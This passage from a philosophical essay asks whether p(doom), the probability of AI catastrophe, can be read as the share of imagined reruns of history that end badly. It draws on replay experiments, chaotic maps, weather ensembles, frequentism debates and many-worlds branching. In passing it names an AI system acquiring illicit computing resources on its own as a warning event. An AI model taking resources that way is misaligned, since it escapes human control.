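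New evidence can even move people's estimates further apart. In the essay's example, a new AI model finds a great many unknown security holes in software. One person might conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and raise their estimate. Another might expect the scare to lead to regulation, and lower theirs.

One critic replied with the example of an inhabited planet that no meteor has ever hit. When its inhabitants see a moon-sized meteor approaching, they can work out what it will do from known physics. The critic thought AI was similar, because both sides argue from algorithms, economics and geopolitics, about which there is plenty of evidence. The critic added that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and see how they fared. The essay's author answered that the meteor's mechanism isn't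 in dispute, and that unlimited computing power doesn't supply the evidence needed to choose between theories that fit the past equally well.

The author's answer is logically correct, but its conclusion depends on the theories predicting the same evidence, which the mathematics can't establish. Rival views of AI may well predict different behavior from systems under test, long before any catastrophe. The author allowed that some theories fit the record better than others, but thought that each side could adjust its theory until it fitted. Under the essay's own rule, though, adjusting a theory makes it longer and so lowers its credence.

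Even if screening is complete, there could still be a share. The critic's million simulated civilisations are in effect reruns. Once someone specifies the laws, the starting states and what counts as catastrophe, a definite fraction of them ends in catastrophe, whether or not anyone on Earth could discover it. The essay's argument is about what people can learn from evidence about the probability, so it counts against treating anyone's p(doom) as a measurement of the share but doesn't show that there is no share.

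AI as Normal Technology argues that forecasters have too little evidence to back their numbers, though they could in principle find more. The essay about non-canonical probabilities argues instead that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power and perfect logic would find no single answer. As a remedy, it proposes that rival camps agree in advance on events that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and on which way each event should move everyone's estimate.

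The essay's other objection does apply to shares. To calculate the share, someone has to mark each rerun as a catastrophe or not. "Permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that after some time, recovery never comes. A simulation stopped at any finite date can't show this, because people might recover the day after. Any rule that always returns a verdict after a finite time therefore gets some histories wrong, and by the essay's calculation, each halving of the error requires at least one more bit of detail, which no computation or data can supply. Permanent loss of control has the same difficulty. Hubinger's narrower event avoids it, because each rerun either has people alive on a fixed date in September 2036 or doesn't.

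## What is held fixed when history is rerun

In *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected evolution to take a radically different path in any replay. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, noticed that Gould had described two different experiments. In one, evolution restarts from exactly the same state and may still turn out differently. In the other, someone changes a small early event before restarting, which leads to a different outcome.

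Beatty's later blog post, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, calls these the identical and altered versions. The results of one don't determine the results of the other. If the laws of nature are deterministic, identical replays always end the same way, even if moving one molecule at the start would have changed the outcome. In other cases an alteration makes no difference. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

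Anyone who interprets p(doom) as a share of reruns has to choose between identical and altered reruns. Altered reruns also need a rule for what to change and by how much.

### Exact replays

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world at one moment fixes everything that happens later, so every exact replay from the evening of Hubinger's post ends the same way. The share of reruns in which everyone is dead by September 2036 is then either 0 or 1. Any estimate strictly between 0 and 1, including Yampolskiy's 99.99%, is wrong as an estimate of this share, though Hubinger's "more than 10%" might still be a sensible credence.

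If the laws of nature involve chance, exact replays can differ. A radium atom that decays on a Tuesday in one replay may last for centuries in another, even though the atom and its surroundings started out the same. The share of replays that end in catastrophe should then match the objective chance of catastrophe given the whole state of the world that evening, assuming that an imagined series of reruns has a frequency at all. The laws determine what varies and how to weight the variations, so nobody has to choose. The share could still be very close to 0 or 1 if chance events rarely affect the outcome.

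Under the many-worlds interpretation, the laws of physics are deterministic, so an exact replay of the whole quantum state produces the same branches with the same weights every time. Any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 therefore has to come from the branches within a single run.

Beatty thinks Gould mainly had in mind chance events and replays starting from identical conditions. Gould's example was *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal that may be an ancestor of all vertebrates. Many of the animals living alongside it left no descendants, and Gould suspected that *Pikaia* survived by luck. To test this, one would rerun history repeatedly from the same point before the extinctions and see how often *Pikaia* survives. An altered replay that begins by killing *Pikaia* would show how much its survival mattered, but not whether it was lucky.

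Beatty also finds altered replays hard to reconcile with determinism. If the laws are deterministic, history cannot go exactly as it did until 8 September and then differ by one molecule. Some philosophers allow a "minor miracle" in the imagined world to produce the difference. The conflict with determinism is a problem for anyone who wants each rerun to be something that could really have followed our past, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know how sensitive the outcome is to small changes.

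### Slightly different starting states

Even under deterministic laws, altered replays can give a share between 0 and 1. A simple formula is enough to demonstrate this. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it at every step with 4x(1 − x). Call it a catastrophe if x is above 0.9 at some step chosen in advance. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by 0.001:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
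|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.300 | 0.840 | 0.538 | 0.994 | 0.321 | 0.989 |
| Second run | 0.301 | 0.842 | 0.533 | 0.996 | 0.258 | 0.808 |

If the chosen step is 3, both runs end in catastrophe. If it is 9, only the first does.

The runs separate because small differences between them roughly double at each step. Write x as sin²(a), where a is an angle. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(a) cos²(a) = sin²(2a), so each step exactly doubles the angle and the difference between the angles of two runs. Catastrophe occurs when x is above 0.9, which means the angle is within about 18.4° of 90°. This pattern repeats every 180°, so catastrophe takes up 36.9° of every 180°, or 20.5%.

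If a great many runs start from values spread evenly over an interval only 10⁻¹⁰ wide, they occupy a large part of the range between 0 and 1 after about 33 steps, because 33 doublings multiply a difference by about 8.6 billion. By step 40 their angles have gone round many times, and the share of runs above 0.9 is within half a percentage point of 20.5%. If the interval is 10⁻²⁰ wide instead, the runs are still within about a hundred-millionth of one another at step 40, so the share is either 100% or 0% unless they straddle 0.9. These runs need about 66 steps to spread out, after which their share also settles near 20.5%.

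So the share of reruns in which x is above 0.9 at step 40 is undefined until we specify how much the starting values vary. But the share is nearly the same for all spreads much wider than 10⁻¹², and the shape of the starting distribution hardly matters either. The starting values that lead to catastrophe at step 40 form extremely thin stripes, with safe values between them, and the stripes take up about 20.5% of every small stretch. A flat, bell-shaped or lopsided distribution therefore puts about 20.5% of its weight on the stripes, as long as it is almost level across each stripe and its neighbouring gap.

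Henri Poincaré used this kind of reasoning, now called the method of arbitrary functions, to explain why gamblers who disagree about how hard a croupier spins a roulette wheel can still agree about the probability of red. The method requires catastrophic and safe starting states to be finely mixed, in the same proportion everywhere the starting distribution reaches. Not all sensitive systems meet this condition. A ball near the top of a ridge between two valleys can roll either way, but the share of balls that end in the left valley depends on the share that start on the left of the ridge. The method also fails if the starting distribution gives extra weight to the states that lead to one outcome, as it would if someone had picked the starting values for their results.

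A LessWrong post, *A butterfly's view of probability*, proposes the same definition for real events. The probability of an election result, for example, would be the share of small changes to the present universe that lead to it. According to the post, minute changes would not have time to grow, so the share would be 0 or 1. If the changes were enormous, most of the altered universes would not contain the candidates. The post conjectures that the share hardly changes over a wide range of sizes in between, much as the density of air is almost the same in any small volume that still contains a great many molecules.

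One commenter had long talked about the "true probability" of human-level AI by 2040 and welcomed a definition of it. The definition lets a forecaster give an event a 30% probability and add that the share itself, which the post calls the butterfly probability, has a 50% chance of lying between 20% and 40%. Another commenter objected that picking a universe "uniformly at random" from those near ours means nothing until someone specifies a distribution, and that the choice of distribution will strongly influence the answer. This objection is serious in general, but it matters little where the outcomes are finely mixed, because all smooth distributions then give nearly the same share.

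Nobody has shown that catastrophic and safe futures are mixed in this way, and for AI there are reasons to doubt that one share would hold over a wide range of changes. Moving air molecules may eventually change which engineer notices a fault without changing how hard alignment is. Larger changes, such as a different head of research at one company, may give a different share that is just as steady. Extinction is permanent, whereas x can rise above 0.9 and fall again. If exceeding 0.9 at any step counted as a catastrophe, the share would keep rising towards 1 with more steps. A share of reruns that end in extinction therefore needs a deadline, such as Hubinger's ten years.

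### A probability that is neither chance nor credence

The 20.5% is hard to classify. Each starting value leads to one definite result, so it isn't an objective chance in the usual sense. But people with very different opinions about the starting value would arrive at the same figure, so it doesn't seem to be only a matter of opinion either.

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold used the same formula in a 2021 book, *Beyond Chance and Credence*. *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry* (Robertson and Franklin 2024), a review of the book, describes Myrvold's version as a gadget in which a ball repeatedly moves vertically to a parabola and then horizontally to a diagonal line. Two people, Alice and Bob, disagree about where the ball began, but within five steps a variety of starting distributions come close to the same U-shaped one, which has most of its weight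 near the two ends. This is why x is above 0.9 in 20.5% of runs, although values above 0.9 make up only a tenth of the range.

Alice and Bob don't need to be very ignorant. In one of Myrvold's examples, the hand placing the ball shakes by a nanometre, and after 32 steps that is enough to change which of two zones is the better bet. Myrvold calls the resulting probabilities "epistemic chances". They start as someone's credences, and the physics then makes nearly all reasonable credences converge. Myrvold doubts that anyone could obtain them from the physics alone, and compares the attempt to getting "soup from a stone". Robertson and Franklin prefer to call them "objectified credences", partly because "chance" suggests an explanation of why things happen, whereas Myrvold explains why people should expect them to happen.

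Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, had already argued for a third kind of probability that doesn't start from anyone's beliefs. Lyon first rules out chance. Suppose the world is deterministic, a catastrophe is coming, and its chance today is 0.1. By Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows that chance should have a credence of 0.1, even if they also know the laws and the whole of the past. But the laws and the past together entail the catastrophe, so that person's credence should be 1. To avoid the contradiction, Lyon concludes that the chance was never 0.1. Carl Hoefer replies that the laws and the past reveal too much when combined and so shouldn't count as admissible evidence. Lyon admits that the dispute is partly about how to use the word "chance".

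The second step is to rule out credence. Physicists explain why an ice cube melted in warm water by pointing out that almost all the possible arrangements of its molecules lead to melting. They give a tiny probability to its staying frozen, but this can't be their present credence, because they already know that it melted. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer suggested that it might be the credence they should have had beforehand. Lyon answers that probabilities don't work this way in other cases where they express ignorance. For example, when people say that an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, they are expressing their present uncertainty.

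Lyon concludes that the figure for the ice cube is a "counterfactual probability", which measures how robust an outcome is across a class of alternative situations. Lyon borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. If a world war would have broken out even without the assassination in Sarajevo, that is a fact about Europe in 1914 that a list of actual events would omit. A high share of catastrophes among slightly altered replays would be the same sort of fact about the present. It would mean that catastrophe is overdetermined, so that it would happen despite nearly any small change.

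Both philosophers therefore describe a kind of probability between chance and credence, but neither gives a way to calculate it for AI. Lyon only sketches how to weight the alternative situations by their similarity to the actual one, and accepts that counterfactual probabilities don't obey the Principal Principle. For example, someone who knew the starting value to 30 decimal places could calculate whether x will be above 0.9 at step 40, and should then ignore the 20.5%. Myrvold's Alice and Bob disagree about where the ball starts but agree on how it moves. AI forecasters disagree about how AI development works, so Myrvold's method gives no reason to expect their estimates to converge.

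### Varying everything the speaker doesn't know

People who imagine rerunning history may let much more vary than small details about molecules. Their reruns may include every way the world could be, for all the speaker knows, with more plausible possibilities coming up more often. A commenter on the butterfly post defined probability this way, as the fraction of imaginable future worlds in which an event happens.

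Under this protocol, the share equals a coherent speaker's credence c, because the protocol uses the speaker's own credences as weights and so yields the expected share, E[s]. For example, a speaker evenly split between shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gets back their original credence of 50%.

Under this protocol, "catastrophe happens in 50% of reruns" is only another way of saying "my credence is 50%". Imagining the reruns may still help someone notice a possibility they have left out, but it doesn't answer Cosmos Institute's objection that a credence can't be wrong about the world. The "concerned" group's 25% and the "skeptical" group's 0.1% would both be correct, because each group would be describing its own set of reruns.

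Some of these reruns are also impossible. Someone who doesn't know whether a certain digit of pi is odd would have to include reruns where it is odd and reruns where it is even, although only one is possible. Some of the reruns where alignment is easy may be impossible in the same way.

### Weather forecasts

Meteorologists rerun the near future on computers, using a public protocol. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explains in *Medium Range Ensemble* that it runs its model once from its best estimate of the current weather and 50 more times with changes to both the starting state and the model's physics. The full forecasts cover 15 days. If a storm reaches a certain town in 20 of the 50 altered runs, the raw probability of a storm there is 40%.

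ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) specifies how the forecasting system introduced on 12 May 2026 varies its starting conditions. Some variations come from 50 alternative estimates of the current weather, which ECMWF makes by adding random errors to the observations. Others are the patterns of error that grow fastest over the next two days. The system also varies 27 uncertain elements in its treatment of clouds, radiation and other processes.

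ECMWF uses fast-growing error patterns to choose its starting states, so they aren't a random sample of possible atmospheres. It does this partly because the model's state has around a billion dimensions, and 50 random changes could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow quickly. The runs would then agree with one another, and the forecast would look more certain than it should. ECMWF's documentation also says that, with imperfect information about the errors, it is difficult even to define a random sample of starting states.

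Forecasters can use an imperfect protocol because they can compare its shares with what happens. UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a training course for forecasters, gives the example of a 50% chance of more than half an inch of rain. Over enough days and places with that forecast, it should rain that much about half the time. Such comparisons can lead forecasters to change the protocol. ECMWF adds the fast-growing patterns because, in its tests, ensembles that used only the 50 alternative estimates of the current weather did not represent the uncertainty reliably.

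A single outcome can't test a forecast in this way. Ideally, the true weather on each day would be a random draw from that day's forecast distribution, as Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* Nobody can check this for a single day, because each day happens only once. Meteorologists have to pool many forecasts, but Dirkson and Buehner show that even then, an ensemble whose members vary too much or too little over the long run can pass several standard tests. Someone who built an ensemble of AI futures would have no record of past catastrophes to pool.

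Weather ensembles also mix two kinds of variation. Small changes to the starting state represent real differences that the atmosphere could amplify. But the laws governing clouds are the same in every possible version of a day, so changes to the model's physics represent only what meteorologists don't know. The 40% forecast is therefore best understood as a credence based partly on computer simulations and corrected partly using past results.

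### Choosing a protocol for AI

Hubinger gives no protocol for the reruns behind his figure, and different reasonable protocols can give very different shares, partly because they can start from different dates. The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues have run something close to a real replay, with twelve populations of *E. coli* that began as identical clones in identical conditions. Beatty reports that after 30,000 generations none of them could feed on a chemical called citrate, but that by 31,500 generations one population could. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed that population's ancestors and let them evolve again. The ability appeared repeatedly, apparently because earlier changes had already made this population unusually likely to acquire it.

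The same could be true of AI. Suppose half of the reruns from 2010, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, reach September 2026 in a state like ours, and 20% of those end in catastrophe. The other half reach it with much less advanced AI, and 2% of those end in catastrophe. The share from 2010 is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, but the share from a September 2026 like ours is 0.20. Both figures are correct. A historian asking whether the danger was always likely might want the first, while someone worried about the next ten years needs the second. If the laws of physics are deterministic and the reruns differ only by very small changes, starting too late can also push the share to 0 or 1, because the changes need time to grow large enough to affect the outcome.

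A second choice is whether to hold the difficulty of alignment fixed. Exact replays and tiny physical changes keep it fixed, so with the earlier numbers the share is either 0.9 or 0.1, and a speaker whose p(doom) is 50% doesn't know which. A protocol that lets the difficulty vary can give 0.5, but only because the speaker is evenly divided. Handfield and Wilson discuss a similar choice in *Chance and Context*. They argue that what counts as the chance of an event depends on which body of evidence is held fixed, and that a chance that takes more detail into account overrides one that takes less. If they are right, then for anyone who can find out how difficult alignment actually is, a share that holds that difficulty fixed is a better guide than one that averages over it.

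The same question applies to the people involved. If the reruns start on the evening of the post, the AI companies have their actual staff, at least at first, and Coxon has already given the warning. If they start a week earlier, there may be some in which Coxon never resigns and the public never hears the warning. Reruns with strangers in place of the staff would be a poor guide to credence, but they would show how much the outcome depends on who the staff are.

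Finally, the reruns normally include our own choices. If a company might pause its training next year, it pauses in some reruns and not in others, and the overall share of catastrophes averages over both. The company can't decide whether to pause by comparing the two groups. Suppose 30% of the reruns with a pause end in catastrophe, against 10% of those without. This may be because companies pause mainly after alarming test results, rather than because pausing is dangerous. To find out what a pause does, one would run two sets of reruns from the same starting states, imposing a pause in one set and preventing it in the other. A company would need these altered replays to make its decision, although Beatty thinks they misrepresent Gould's experiment.

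## Whether an imagined series of reruns has a frequency

Under one possible protocol, every rerun starts on the evening of 8 September 2026 with some air molecules slightly out of place, and stops in September 2036. Choosing this protocol doesn't guarantee that catastrophe would occur in a definite fraction of the reruns. Nobody will carry them out, so the fraction would have to be a fact about something that never happens.

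There is clearly a fact about what share of reruns would end in catastrophe if the laws of nature are deterministic and the protocol lists a thousand exact starting states. Each state leads to one outcome, and the share is the number of catastrophes divided by a thousand. But if the laws involve chance, or the protocol draws its starting states at random, a second batch of a thousand reruns would probably give a different count from the first. If each rerun has an 11% chance of catastrophe, a batch contains 110 catastrophes on average, but about one batch in six contains 100 or fewer. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could therefore be correct as a statement of chance even if no more than 10% of a thousand reruns ended in catastrophe.

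### Hypothetical frequentism

History from September 2026 happens only once, so the actual frequency of catastrophe can't tell us its probability. Pruss (2012), *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, also points out that finite frequencies are fractions of whole numbers, whereas quantum physics allows irrational probabilities. People who want every probability to be a frequency usually avoid these problems by making the imagined series infinite.

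Hypothetical frequentism is the view that the probability of an outcome is the limit its relative frequency would have in an infinite sequence of trials. For AI, the trials are reruns under the chosen protocol. If f(n) is the fraction of the first n reruns that contain a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is p when f(n) would get as close to p as you like, and stay that close, as n grows.

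Hájek (2009), in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, argues against this definition and concludes that frequentism has dim prospects. Pruss, who defends a version of frequentism with infinite sequences, still calls fourteen of the fifteen arguments strong. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, replies to all fifteen to defend a more modest frequentism. Some of the arguments concern mathematical refinements, such as infinitely small probabilities, that hardly matter for AI, but several apply directly to reruns of history.

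### Hájek's arguments applied to reruns

One argument is that there is no fact about what the imagined sequence would look like. If a coin is never tossed a tenth time, asking whether that toss would have landed heads is, according to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, like asking for the mass of the tenth planet. Hájek thinks the coin question is worse, because a definite answer would imply that the coin wasn't chancy. Likewise, if the laws of nature involve chance, there is no fact about whether the tenth rerun from September 2026 would end in catastrophe. The argument is weaker under deterministic laws, because each starting state has a definite result. But if the protocol picks starting states at random, there is still no fact about which one it would pick tenth.

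A frequentist could accept this and say that only the limit has to be definite. But the series the protocol could produce don't all have the same limit, and some have none. A fair coin could land heads forever, which gives a limit of 1. It could also land heads once, tails once, heads twice, tails twice, heads four times, tails four times, with the runs continuing to double. The proportion of heads then rises to about two thirds after each run of heads and falls back to a half after each run of tails, so it has no limit. Hájek argues that such sequences are no more impossible than a well-mixed one. Similarly, if each rerun has a 10% chance of catastrophe, humanity could survive all of them. Hypothetical frequentism would then put the probability of catastrophe at 0, although by assumption it is 10%.

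The limit also depends on the order of the trials. Suppose every tenth rerun ends in catastrophe, so that the frequency tends to 10%. An infinite series would contain infinitely many catastrophes and infinitely many survivals, so someone could list the same reruns by alternating between the two, and the frequency would tend to 50%. A finite series doesn't have this problem, since a hundred catastrophes in a thousand reruns make 10% in any order. The objection is more serious for reruns than for coins, because coin tosses happen one after another and the frequentist can say that this order is the right one. Reruns of history all begin on the same evening, and none comes before another unless someone imagines them happening in turn.

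Reruns answer another of Hájek's arguments better than ordinary repetitions do. Hájek imagines someone throwing darts at a bullseye. Practice improves the player's aim and a string of hits may build confidence, so the throws aren't repetitions of the same trial, and their long-run frequency needn't be the probability of a hit on this throw. A natural answer is to imagine a long series of throws with the player's skill fixed at its current level. Rerunning history does this, because every run begins with the same people in the same condition and nobody remembers the previous one. Hájek replies that once the skill is fixed, the player's tendency to hit the bullseye accounts for the probability, and the frequency has become an "idle wheel". This seems right for AI too. If a tenth of reruns would end in catastrophe, the state of the world in September 2026 explains why, and the reruns add nothing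 to that explanation.

### The strong law of large numbers

The natural response to a series in which humanity always survives is that it would be a freak. With a 10% chance of catastrophe each time, the probability of surviving even the first thousand reruns is below 10⁻⁴⁵. The strong law of large numbers makes this response precise. If the reruns are independent and each has the same probability p of catastrophe, then

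P( f(n) tends to p as n grows ) = 1.

The frequency can fail to settle at p even though it has probability 1 of settling there. For example, humanity could survive every rerun. That series has probability 0, and so does the whole set of series in which the frequency doesn't settle at p.

The law can't define p, because it implies nothing about the series until p is given. With p = 0.1, the probability that the first three reruns go survival, survival, catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. With p = 0.5, it is 0.125. Calculations like these give every set of infinite series its probability. The series in which the frequency of catastrophe settles at 10% have a total probability of 1 if p is 0.1, but 0 if p is 0.5. Defining the probability of catastrophe as the frequency that would almost certainly emerge is therefore circular, because "almost certainly" means "with probability 1".

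The law does prove the weaker claim that at least one possible series has catastrophes at exactly the frequency p, because a set of series with probability 1 can't be empty. Van Fraassen (1977), in *Relative Frequencies*, shows that for any list of events, even an infinite one, a single series can match all their probabilities. If a forecaster gives extinction a probability of 0.1 by 2036 and 0.2 by 2050, some possible series of reruns matches both figures. We can therefore interpret such forecasts as frequencies without contradiction, but we can't infer from this which series would occur.

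Van Fraassen also shows that frequencies can't match probabilities for every event. Suppose a machine gun fires point-sized bullets at a target, and the probability of hitting any region is proportional to its area. The points it actually hits have a total area of zero, so the probability of hitting one of them is 0, but the frequency is 1 because every bullet does. Similarly, if a rerun protocol spreads its weight smoothly over a continuous range of starting states, the states it actually uses have a total weight of 0, but every rerun starts from one of them. This doesn't affect the share of catastrophes, but it means that weight and frequency are distinct quantities, even in an infinite series.

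### Replaying a single decision

Philosophers have used an imagined series of replays to argue that an unrepeated choice has a definite chance. The best-known version comes from Peter van Inwagen's "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020) quotes it at length. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and neither the past nor the laws of nature determine which she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and replays events from there, a thousand times.

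Van Inwagen expects the ratio of truths to lies to settle at some value, say half and half. Anyone who has watched 726 replays will feel that the result of the 727th is due to chance. The original choice was no different from the replays, so it too was due to chance, whether or not God ever replays anything. Van Inwagen concludes that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance, which threatens the idea that it is free. If this reasoning works, it should also apply to ten years of history, and AI catastrophe would have a definite chance as long as its occurrence is undetermined.

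The philosopher Christopher Franklin objected that the experiment is impossible, because the same world can't have two futures. Bernáth and Tőzsér answer that God could rerun the choice without turning back time. God could wait for Alice to choose, erase her memory of it, put every particle back where it was and let her choose again. Reruns of history likewise need only copies of the starting state.

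Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, published in 2013, made a more damaging objection, which is that nothing in the story gives the ratio any reason to settle. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, but the law applies only if Alice has the same definite probability of lying in every replay, which is what the replays were supposed to establish. Alice might lie the first time, tell the truth the next 9 times, lie the next 90 times, tell the truth the next 900 times, and so on. With catastrophes in place of lies, the count would go like this:

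| Reruns so far | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes so far | 1 | 1 | 91 | 91 | 9,091 |
| Share so far | 100% | 10% | 91% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

The share would be about 9% after a thousand reruns and about 91% after ten thousand. Buchak points out that the story gives no grounds for calling such a series wildly unlikely unless each replay already has a probability.

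Buchak suggests that free choices may have no objective probability until someone makes them, and draws on Hájek's argument that physics allows this. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if a physicist makes a certain measurement, but according to Hájek it gives no probability that the physicist will choose to make it. If Buchak's suggestion is right, the share of reruns that end in AI catastrophe may have no definite value, since it depends partly on people's choices.

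The share of reruns that end in catastrophe could still have limits. Suppose catastrophe has a 5% chance if a company pauses its training and a 20% chance if it doesn't, but the decision to pause has no probability. If the proportion of reruns with a pause swings between 1/11 and 10/11, as in Buchak's series, the share of catastrophes swings between about 19% and 6%. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts Buchak's point about the replays but argues that choices have objective probabilities anyway, because people's reasons make some choices likelier than others. These probabilities may have no exact value, but reasons should keep them within a range. On that view, "between 6% and 19%" could be a complete answer even for someone who knew all the facts.

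Bernáth and Tőzsér think that anyone who believes people fully control their choices should go further and give up such probabilities altogether. Two of the four possible results of tossing a fair coin twice have one head and one tail. This makes an even split more likely than two heads, but only because the outcome is a matter of chance. If Alice herself decides what happens in every replay, she also decides the whole pattern and therefore the proportion of lies, which leaves nothing for a probability to explain.

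How much this matters for AI depends on whether human choices are brain processes that obey the same physics as everything else. If they are, a chief executive's decision has whatever probability physics gives it, and the law of large numbers applies to reruns of it. Buchak concedes that it may be hard to deny probabilities to choices that have an ordinary physical description. But the probability would then come from physics, and the reruns would only display it. Buchak's objection to van Inwagen's method therefore holds even for people who see nothing special about free choices.

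### Frequencies as approximations

Steeger agrees that Hájek's arguments defeat the attempt to define probability by what would happen in an infinite series, but thinks a limiting frequency can still describe a long finite series well, even if no infinite series could exist. Steeger borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science John Norton between a limiting value and an infinite system that has that value. A sphere of radius r has a ratio of surface area to volume of 3/r, which tends to 0 as the sphere grows. Zero is a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres, even though there is no such thing as an infinite sphere.

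Steeger defines the probability of an outcome in a finite class of cases as its limiting frequency in an infinite series chosen to represent the class, provided that this limiting frequency is within some tolerance ε of the frequency in the actual cases. For example, a tossed coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time. A probability of one half for this outcome meets the definition with a tolerance of 0.05, but not with a tolerance below 0.01 and about a quarter of a million tosses.

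This deals with several of Hájek's objections. The frequency in a finite class doesn't depend on order. The infinite series is now only a convenient way to specify p, so any series with the right limit will do, and there need be no fact about how the tenth toss would land. Freak series don't matter, because nobody would choose one as the representative. Steeger also regards the circularity of appealing to the strong law as harmless, since the appeal at least shows that frequentism is self-consistent.

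P(doom) has only one actual case, so the frequency of catastrophe will be 0 or 1, and a probability of 0.1 will be off by either 0.1 or 0.9. It would count as accurate in both cases only with a tolerance of at least 0.9, which would also admit every other figure from 0.1 to 0.9. Steeger admits that no strict tolerance makes the definition work for a one-off event and relies instead on a finite number of imagined repetitions. If someone tosses a fair coin once and then destroys it, we can still reasonably believe that about half of a large number of tosses would have landed heads. Physicists reason similarly when they work out the properties of one gas by imagining many gases that differ only in their microscopic details.

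Steeger's defence shows that a modest version of the rerun reading can make sense. On this version, if history ran ten thousand times from September 2026, about a tenth of the runs would end in catastrophe. The series is finite, so the problem of order doesn't arise. But the belief about the coin rests on its symmetry and on long experience with other coins, and the belief about the gas rests on a well-tested theory. Forecasters have nothing comparable for AI, and Steeger's defence doesn't help them find the share of runs that would end in catastrophe.

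If the laws involve chance, the modest version also needs the word "probably", because ten thousand reruns could all end well. Van Inwagen conceded this about Alice: "we can say what would probably have happened". A frequentist who explains that "probably" by imagining many batches of ten thousand reruns will need the word again to describe the batches. Steeger accepts this regress, which is reasonable for someone who has stable frequencies to describe. But Steeger's account covers only the objective probabilities of science and explicitly excludes, for example, a person's confidence that it will rain tomorrow. Most people who give a p(doom) describe it as much more like that confidence than like the bias of a coin.

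### Reruns as an illustration

Someone who accepts all this can use reruns to illustrate the probability instead of defining it. The probability itself may come from the weights of the starting states, objective chance or the speaker's own credence, depending on the laws and the protocol. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, it may also come from branch weights, which don't require imagining any reruns.

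This position is much easier to defend than hypothetical frequentism. It starts with the probability, so it can use the strong law without circularity to conclude that the frequency in a long series of independent reruns would almost certainly match that probability. A mismatch would be very unlikely and wouldn't change the probability. The earlier arithmetic for two reruns also still holds, because it used only the probability of catastrophe in each rerun and didn't require an infinite series.

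This is a problem for people who wanted reruns because they distrust any probability that isn't a frequency. The weights in a protocol aren't frequencies, and neither are objective chances, unless someone can repair hypothetical frequentism. Mario Hubert's recent "typicality frequentism", which Steeger discusses, also relies on more than frequencies. It defines probability as the value that frequencies typically approach, but it first has to stipulate which states of the world count as typical. Cosmos Institute's complaint that p(doom) can't be wrong about the world can still be answered if the number behind the illustration is a chance or a weight from a physical protocol, but imagining the reruns adds nothing to that answer.

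Explaining a credence as a share of reruns can also mislead. A listener who hears "10%" may imagine a hundred Earths, with a catastrophe on ten of them. But a speaker who is unsure only about a fact that is the same in every rerun, such as how hard alignment is, would expect all hundred to end the same way.

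## Whether quantum branches have definite shares

Reruns of history are imaginary, but if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, all the futures that branch off from September 2026 exist. The share that contain a catastrophe would then be a fact about the world, like the share of white balls in an urn. But one could measure that share by counting the branches that contain a catastrophe or by adding up their weights, and the results usually differ.

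Many physicists take the theory seriously. In *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) cite a survey in which it was by far the most popular realist interpretation, meaning one that treats quantum theory as a description of reality and not only as a tool for prediction. They also call the theory's treatment of probability "strongly contested".

### How decoherence produces branches

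A quantum state with several components doesn't always describe several worlds. For example, when an electron is in a combination of two positions, the two components interfere and produce patterns that neither would produce alone. While they interfere, neither has a separate history.

Larger things lose this interference almost immediately. Air molecules and light scatter off a speck of dust differently depending on where it is, so they quickly spread information about its position through its surroundings. After that, nobody could detect interference between components that have the speck in different places. Physicists call this decoherence, and it follows from the ordinary equations of quantum mechanics. Even the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang can cause it. At the rate given in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Saunders, 2022),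 this radiation alone takes about a second to suppress interference between positions a hundredth of a millimetre apart.

Once the components stop interfering, each one develops as if the others weren't there. Most defenders of many worlds conclude that each is a world, because it behaves like one in every respect. Saunders compares the components to two beams of light that cross in the same electromagnetic field, which we describe as two beams, not as one beam without a definite direction. Critics such as the philosopher Tim Maudlin reply that physicists should first say what matter is made of, and that a wave in an abstract space doesn't contain tables and cats just because parts of it behave like them.

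Decoherence also explains why the branches contain ordinary objects. One can divide a quantum state into components in infinitely many ways, and in most of them the components would be mixtures of live and dead cats. But physical interactions depend on where things are, so decoherence separates components in which things are in different places, which produces branches with either a live cat or a dead one.

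Decoherence is a matter of degree. Interference never vanishes completely, and there is no exact moment at which one branch becomes two. The number of branches depends on how much interference one is willing to ignore and how finely one distinguishes positions. For this reason, *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) says that the number of branches is not well defined. Similarly, two geographers can disagree about how many hills a range contains while agreeing on how much rock there is.

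### Counting branches and adding weights

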